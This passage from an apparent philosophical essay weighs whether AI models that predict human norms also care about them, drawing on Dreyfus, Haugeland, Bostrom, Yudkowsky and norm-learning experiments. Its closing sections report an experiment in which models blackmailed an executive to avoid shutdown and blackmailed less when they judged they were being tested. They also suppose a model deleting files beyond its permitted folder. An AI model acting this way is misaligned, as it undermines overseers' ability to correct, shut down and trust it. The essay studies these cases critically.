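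Leibo and colleagues propose that explicit and implicit norms work through different kinds of memory. People hold an explicit norm in mind while they deliberate, much as a language model uses an instruction in its prompt. Experience gradually builds an implicit norm into the brain's connections, much as training builds regularities into a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. This account of implicit norms is close to Dreyfus's account of skill, though Dreyfus thought that skill also depends on having a body. Leibo and colleagues assume that the mind works this way and argue that the assumption explains the facts about norms more simply than its rivals do, so their theory isn't independent evidence for the assumption.

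The distinction still helps in interpreting the experiments. The surveys tested what models had absorbed into their weights over long training, not whether a model could join an unfamiliar group and work out its customs, as a new employee has to.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented norms that the models could not have seen before. Two AI agents answered difficult exam questions and shared their reasoning only with those who followed a secret custom, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer, a small language model, could watch the others and try to join in. If it broke the custom, they replied "No response." without explaining why.

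Newcomers with only a record of the last ten discussions largely failed to pick up the custom, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. They did much better when the researchers added a component dedicated to inferring the group's norm and editing the newcomers' answers to fit it. But when individual members had their own habits, such as using a particular symbol, the newcomers copied those as well. When one component had to describe a norm that only required including a certain symbol, it produced a rule that also required a triangle and two irrelevant words.

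Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage. They limited answers to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer's accuracy and its success in following the norm both fell steeply. Had it understood which behaviour mattered, it would have dropped the sonnet. Small children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

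Dreyfus's learner improves by noticing which responses go badly, and these newcomers were poor at that. But Wynn and colleagues didn't test people on the task, and people might also struggle to work out why somebody had stopped replying to them. Rules about symbols and word counts are also very different from tact. The experiment best supports Collins's point that people keep collective know-how up to date by taking part, since a new group's customs may have developed after a model's training ended.

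### Do models have tacit knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that predicts norms well has tacit knowledge of them, and the answer depends largely on the definition of "tacit". In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) use the word for information that shapes what a system retrieves and infers but is not a proposition the system can state. A language model's weights seem to meet this definition easily, and the weights of a network that recognises cats probably do too. Chuma and colleagues leave open whether such a system knows anything in Polanyi's sense. Two of them work for a company that sells a memory device they discuss.

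The philosopher Céline Budding argued in 2025 that language models can meet a stricter definition of tacit knowledge, which Martin Davies proposed in 1990. On Davies's view, a person tacitly knows a rule if a single inner cause lies behind all the responses that fit it. He built on an example from Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred short sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another might have learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both would give the same answers, but the causes inside them would differ. If an injury made the second speaker forget one name, she would lose all ten sentences containing it. Davies denied that neural networks were built in a way that allowed such a shared cause, but Budding argues that language models are.

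The same question applies to norms. A model might rate shouting at the movies, phoning in class and arguing in church as inappropriate for three unrelated reasons, or because one mechanism detects that people there are trying to listen. In the second case, it would tacitly know a norm about not disturbing listeners, even if it never stated the norm. The survey studies did not look inside the models, so their results don't show which is the case. The mistake about mumbling hints at some shared mechanism, since the models seem to have carried over a negative rating of mumbling to a setting where it didn't belong.

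Collins's account implies the opposite for the norms that matter most here, because it holds that they can be acquired only by taking part in a society. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language or pass a demanding test of conversation unless it were fully embedded in ordinary human society. Language models have since become fluent without anything most people would call a social life. A defender of Collins could answer that reading what billions of people have written is a kind of embedding, or that the fluency would fail a severe enough test. The first answer gives up most of the claim, and the second requires the defender to specify the test in advance.

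Budding and Collins may not disagree much. Davies's definition is about the structure inside a system, while Collins's is about how the knowledge gets there and stays current. A model could have a single mechanism behind its judgements about disturbing listeners and still become outdated when people change their minds about phones.

### A body, a text and a table

Dreyfus's followers have good reason to feel vindicated about rules. Learning from examples worked far better than typing statements into Cyc, and what a model learns is encoded in its weights, not written as explicit rules. A model's statement of a norm can also be wrong even when its behaviour is partly right, as with the rule that required a triangle.

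Dreyfus's claim that a network needs human needs and a human body to generalise as people do is harder to defend, because GPT-4.5 predicted American judgements about hundreds of odd combinations of behaviour and place. One reply is that the model's competence comes from people with bodies, who wrote the text it learned from. That is true, but it concedes that a model can acquire at least some of that competence without a body. Another reply is that rating a scenario from 0 to 9 is the sort of detached judgement that Dreyfus associated with beginners, and that a tactful person responds without rating anything. This protects his account of skill, but it gives no reason to think that a machine cannot record which behaviour people find decent, and someone trying to give an AI human values would need the record to do only that.

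The strongest remaining evidence for a Dreyfusian is that the models did worst where people say least, as with ordinary conversation in different countries, or where the right answer depends on where one is standing. Larger models or more varied data might remove these failures, as they seem to have removed the one about waving, so the failures are clearer evidence of gaps in the available text than of a permanent limit.

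Defenders of complexity can point out that their thesis predicted none of this would be easy to write by hand, and that it always allowed for learning from people. But good predictions on 555 scenarios do not show that the underlying description is long. An average rating to the nearest hundredth takes just under 10 bits, so the correct answers for all 555 scenarios take about 5,450 bits, or 680 bytes, which would fit on Yudkowsky's single page of Python. The ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies would take about 15 kilobytes, or five pages.

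The length comes from details the surveys left out, such as who was singing on the bus, who else was there, and whether somebody had just died. Distinguishing ten kinds of person who might act and ten who might be watching would make the table for 90 societies a hundred times as long, or about 1.5 megabytes. Many of its entries would be predictable from others, so a shorter program might generate them all. The language model is a program that generates them, but most of its billions of weights are devoted to other things, so its size is as poor a guide to the length of the shortest program as the size of the genome is.

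If human value is fragile, a model's worst error matters more than its typical one. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, but its estimate for waving to a friend was off by 4.70. A system that chose the behaviour with the highest estimate would tend to pick scenarios the model had overrated, such as running in one's own room, which GPT-4.5 rated 8.03 and Americans rated 5.15.

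## Whether understanding values brings caring about them

A system could estimate every rating in those surveys correctly and still not be inclined to behave decently. Con artists are good at predicting what people will find kind and trustworthy, and they use this knowledge to rob them. The two traditions disagree most deeply about how far such knowledge can exist without caring. Heidegger and his readers hold that things make sense only to a being for whom something is at stake, so a machine that cared about nothing would not fully understand the norms it predicted. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think a machine could model human values perfectly and still pursue something else.

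### Care

Heidegger's word for having something at stake is *Sorge*, usually translated as "care". It does not mean affection or worry. Someone who is bored at a party or resents their job also cares in his sense, because how their life goes matters to them.

A carpenter drives nails to fix a board, fixes the board to make a roof, and makes the roof to give somebody shelter. *Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (2024), which applies Heidegger's ideas to these models, explains that such steps always serve a larger purpose, which Heidegger called a "for-the-sake-of-which". The carpenter might be doing it all for the sake of being an honest tradesman or a good father, and a bent nail is a nuisance only because it gets in the way of these purposes.

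The American philosopher John Haugeland, whom Dreyfus inspired, applied this idea to language in a 1979 essay. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, gives his conclusion as "computers don't give a damn". In one of his examples, a woman's pet rat took fright at a dog and ran up inside her jeans. Any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly took the jeans down in public and pulled the rat out. German has different words for "sheepish", depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose correctly only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing, which takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

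Haugeland's claim has not held up as a prediction about translation. Language models translate passages like this well, presumably because people have written so much about embarrassment. The claim could still be true of understanding, if a machine can choose the right word without it, but then he would need to explain what the machine is missing.

In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland says that people can tell what they have been told to do from what they ought to do, and can refuse. A computer may block one program because another has priority over it, but it cannot refuse the highest-priority program. He also thinks that nobody can be right or wrong about anything without caring. A scientist has to care whether theory and observation agree, because otherwise a conflict between them would not lead to any correction.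 If the conflict persists, the scientist may have to face giving up the whole theory, an experience that Haugeland connects with Heidegger's idea of anxiety.

The argument about priority proves less than it seems to. A language model sometimes refuses what a user asks, even though the computer running it carries out every multiplication in its program. Likewise, people refuse orders even though their nerve cells don't choose when to fire. Haugeland could reply that models refuse only because their makers trained them to, but whether people refuse also depends partly on how their parents trained them.

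### Almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis implies that a machine will not acquire good goals just by becoming more intelligent, though its makers may manage to give it good ones.

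Alignment researchers often use contraception to argue that understanding a value doesn't make someone care about it. People who learn that evolution made sex feel good because it leads to reproduction still want what they wanted before, and many still use contraception.

This example and the con artist both show that someone can understand a purpose without adopting it. The claim that understanding a value requires caring about that value therefore looks false, unless we follow McDowell and say that a kind person sees something the con artist misses. Haugeland makes the weaker claim that understanding requires caring about something. The two examples do not show that a being with nothing at stake could understand a purpose, because the people in them have plenty at stake. The con artist knows what it is like to be humiliated, and may use that knowledge to choose his victims.

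Bostrom could even accept Haugeland's claim, because Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not mention understanding. The machine he worries about only needs to predict and plan, and it would be just as dangerous if, as a Heideggerian would say, it didn't truly understand the people it was deceiving. The Heideggerian view would be reassuring only if a machine without care were also bound to be incompetent, and the success of language models makes that much harder to believe than it was in 1979.

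### The genie that knows

Many people have thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be safe because it would know what its makers meant. Richard Loosemore, a critic of Yudkowsky, argued that a machine so confused that it took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about everything else too, and so could never become powerful.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied in a 2013 essay that the genie knows what you meant but doesn't care. A superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they did. But it would act on the goal they had given it, and knowing that they regretted the goal would not give it a reason to change. A reader in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains Yudkowsky's view in the same way, saying that the machine would understand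 people's protests about the drip but they would not change what it did.

Bensinger argues that the makers of a machine cannot rely on its later intelligence to help them write an instruction to obey what they really mean, because they have to set its goal while it is still simple, before it understands what anyone means. Telling it to adopt good values once it is clever enough has the same problem, because the early system needs some test of which values are good, and the makers have to supply it. If the test is slightly wrong, the machine will use its later intelligence to apply the wrong test.

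He added that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, while caring about people is useful for very few. A system that improves itself will therefore tend to become more capable, but nothing comparable pushes it towards kindness.

The argument is sound if systems develop in that order, but language models did not. Their makers first train them to predict text, which teaches them a good deal about what people mean, and only then shape how they behave. The makers can therefore write "be honest" to a system that already knows roughly what honesty is. This removes one obstacle Bensinger described, but it doesn't ensure that the later training gives the system the goal its makers intended.

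### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether this change should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He was writing about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that understanding human values was different from caring about them. But he thought there was a third task between the two, producing an explicit function that could rate how good any outcome was. If a machine merely understands values, its makers may not be able to use that understanding, because the machine might lie or say nothing. When asked, GPT-4 would say which outcomes were good, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as reliable as an average person's.

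He claimed that MIRI had expected this middle task to be hard, and that this was one of its reasons for thinking alignment as a whole was hard. If a model could now do most of the task, alignment should be somewhat easier than MIRI had believed, even though nobody had shown that the model cared about anything.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of value matters because a machine's makers have to get something complex into its preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might need them, but rough bearings are not why it doesn't work.

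Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, also objected that it is easy to know you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but much harder to identify something that stays good when a powerful system pushes it to extremes. Answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough for that. This is the fragility argument again, and it makes Barnett's comparison with an average person look too generous, because people's everyday moral judgements have never had to withstand such strong optimisation.

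Barnett asked Soares to name a moral judgement that people can make but models would still be unable to make by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do. He did not expect it to propose an indirect method like coherent extrapolated volition. But few people would propose one either, and Soares admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability Barnett had asked about.

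Other participants argued about whether GPT-4 had made the goal shorter to state. A short program can now ask a language model what is good. One critic pointed out that an equally short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. Defenders replied that a stranger would be slow and know little about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

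The most useful reply was that a better grasp of human values need not make a system more likely to pursue them, because the same knowledge can make competing goals easier to specify as well. Let W be everything a system has learned about the world, and let K(g | W) be the number of bits needed to pick out a goal g, given W. Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out what people value and 15 to pick out what they can be persuaded to approve of. If the probability that training produces a goal is proportional to 2^(−K(g | W)), the second goal is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the first. A better model of the world might reduce these figures to 15 and 10 bits, but the ratio would still be 32. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely real training follows such a rule.

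### What the early texts say

The older documents support Yudkowsky on one point and Barnett on another. As Barnett himself shows, MIRI's technical agenda says that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions is not sufficient, and that they must also build it to pursue those intentions. Bensinger's 2013 essay makes the same point, so MIRI clearly held this view before GPT-4 appeared.

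But the same agenda says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible "even for simple tasks", and proposes that machines learn them from data. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the story of Mickey Mouse, who floods a room by telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic fictional picture of AI. The broom's objective leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. An Arbital page from the same period describes a function that would infer what people value from all the available evidence, and reports that critics had immediately found fault with every formal proposal for one.

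The essay about the burning building is harder to classify. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so the story cannot be about a machine that fails to understand English. Yudkowsky also gives the pump a regret button for the user to press if the result is bad, and sets the pump to make a press extremely unlikely. A flaming beam then kills the user as they reach for the button. The story shows a powerful process pursuing a faulty target, which fits his later explanation. But it does this by showing how hard it is to specify a target, so readers understandably thought specification was the problem.

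MIRI also seems to have expected understanding to arrive late. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be this good at language so early. If a machine that understood English could take over the world very soon afterwards, there would be little time to ask it about human values. Barnett seems right that this part of the older case has weakened. The argument about making a system act on those values remains, and GPT-4's answers are little evidence against it.

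A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 people on LessWrong often imagined a machine that would follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what the user meant. That is true, and it is better evidence about whether models care about human values than their answers to ethical questions, because it concerns what they do. But the evidence comes mostly from systems that were not optimising very hard.

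### Attention without care

The Heideggerian view has also changed in response to language models. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that they work and can pick out what is relevant without the regress of rules that Dreyfus described, but argues that they do so by calculation and without care.

The calculation uses a mechanism called attention. Another of Haugeland's examples is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." To interpret "it", the model compares a list of numbers for that word with a list for each other word and scores how relevant each one is. If "raincoat" scores 2, "bathtub" 1 and "left" 0, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. It then combines information from the three words in those proportions. Real models do this many times, with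 different measures of relevance learned in training.

Shakeri writes that the mechanism works by "mathematically *demanding* relevance", whereas a person would care about it. A person who finds a wet raincoat cares because they have a floor to keep dry and a bus to catch. Shakeri argues that people care because they die. Their choices matter to them because their time is limited, but a model has no such limit, so it has nothing at stake. Shakeri also distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can give one reading of a situation a 60 per cent probability and another 40 per cent, but it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of probabilities, or that sometimes one should not optimise at all.

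Shakeri's main example is a hospital algorithm that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. An engineer would say that its objective was wrong. Shakeri agrees but adds that a human manager carrying out a harmful policy might feel that something was wrong and stop, whereas the algorithm has no position from which to question its goal.

Shakeri's view that AI cannot question its goals is surprisingly close to Bensinger's genie, which also has no reason to abandon the goal it started with. Yet Shakeri concludes that alignment is a "pseudo-problem". He argues that people should treat AI as equipment, like a hammer, and leave any decision with irreversible consequences to a human being who will have to live with the result. That is good advice for a triage algorithm that makes recommendations to a doctor. It is less helpful for systems that act for hours on their own, because someone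 still has to make them stop when a person should decide. If these systems really cannot question their goals, it is even more important that the goals are right.

Shakeri calls the paper an interpretive mapping and doesn't claim that mathematical operations are literally ways of existing. So little can be concluded from the word "demanding", since one could describe the chemistry of a nerve cell just as coldly. Shakeri replies that an animal's brain calculates within a life that the animal can lose, while an AI system minimises its error "as its entire being". That is inaccurate for most language models. The training procedure reduces the error by adjusting the weights, and the finished model then runs with its weights fixed. What the model pursues, if anything, need not be lower error, just as people pursue many things besides the reproduction for which evolution selected them.

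### Telling understanding from prediction

If a machine predicted every human judgement correctly, it is not obvious what could show that it failed to understand them. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue that understanding is an unobservable state, which we attribute to other people because doing so helps us predict their behaviour without knowing what goes on in their brains. On this view, if attributing understanding to a machine is equally useful, there may be no further fact for Haugeland to insist on.

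Shanahan (2024) corrects misreadings of his earlier work in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He argues that the fact that a chatbot's language model only predicts the next word does not show that the chatbot cannot have beliefs. The model itself is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Questions about understanding or wanting are better asked about that system, which may remember things, use tools and act.

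Asking a system more questions about right and wrong would not show whether it cares about them, because a system that only predicts human judgments well could answer them too. We would learn more from watching what it does when following a norm makes its task harder. Someone who cares about honesty tells the truth when lying would be easier, and notices a problem with a task before anyone points it out. Haugeland's scientist does both. Researchers could also find the internal pattern that makes the system judge an act dishonest, and strengthen or weaken it. If this changed the system's verdicts but not its conduct, its knowledge of honesty would not be guiding what it does.

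These tests bear on whether a system cares in a practical sense, that is, whether its knowledge of a norm reliably governs what it does. Alignment researchers need to know little more than that. A Heideggerian wants to know whether anything is at stake for the system itself, and it is hard to think of any behaviour that would settle this. The Heideggerian claim is therefore hard to refute, but it is also little help in predicting what a machine will do.

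### Stating a rule and breaking it

Some AI models have stated a norm correctly and then acted against it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before doing it. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

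This counts against the hope that a machine which understands what people value will act accordingly. It fits the orthogonality thesis, but it does not show that these models were single-mindedly pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had designed the situation so that blackmail was almost the only way for the models to avoid being shut down, and the models may partly have been continuing a story that seemed to be heading towards blackmail. Their failure also resembles ordinary human weakness, since people who keep smoking when they know it is bad for them can still care about their lives.

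For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence for Haugeland. People who care a great deal also break rules they accept. The models wrote about the ethical problem before acting, and nobody can tell from the text whether anything like conflict lay behind it, so the experiment doesn't support the reply that a person, unlike the models, would at least feel torn.

Other failures of this kind would be harder to interpret. Suppose a model is allowed to change the files in one company folder but deletes a file in another. It may have misjudged its limits, as Dreyfus would expect of a machine that misreads situations, or it may have known them and crossed them anyway, like Bensinger's genie. One way to find out is to describe the action to the same model in a separate conversation and ask whether it was allowed. If the model says no, it probably had the knowledge and did not act on it. If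 it says yes, it needs a better grasp of what its limits mean.

Even if a model stayed within its limits in every test, Yudkowsky could object that a clever system with other goals would also behave well while its makers were watching. Anthropic's experiment gives this objection some support, because one of the company's own models resorted to blackmail much less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real.
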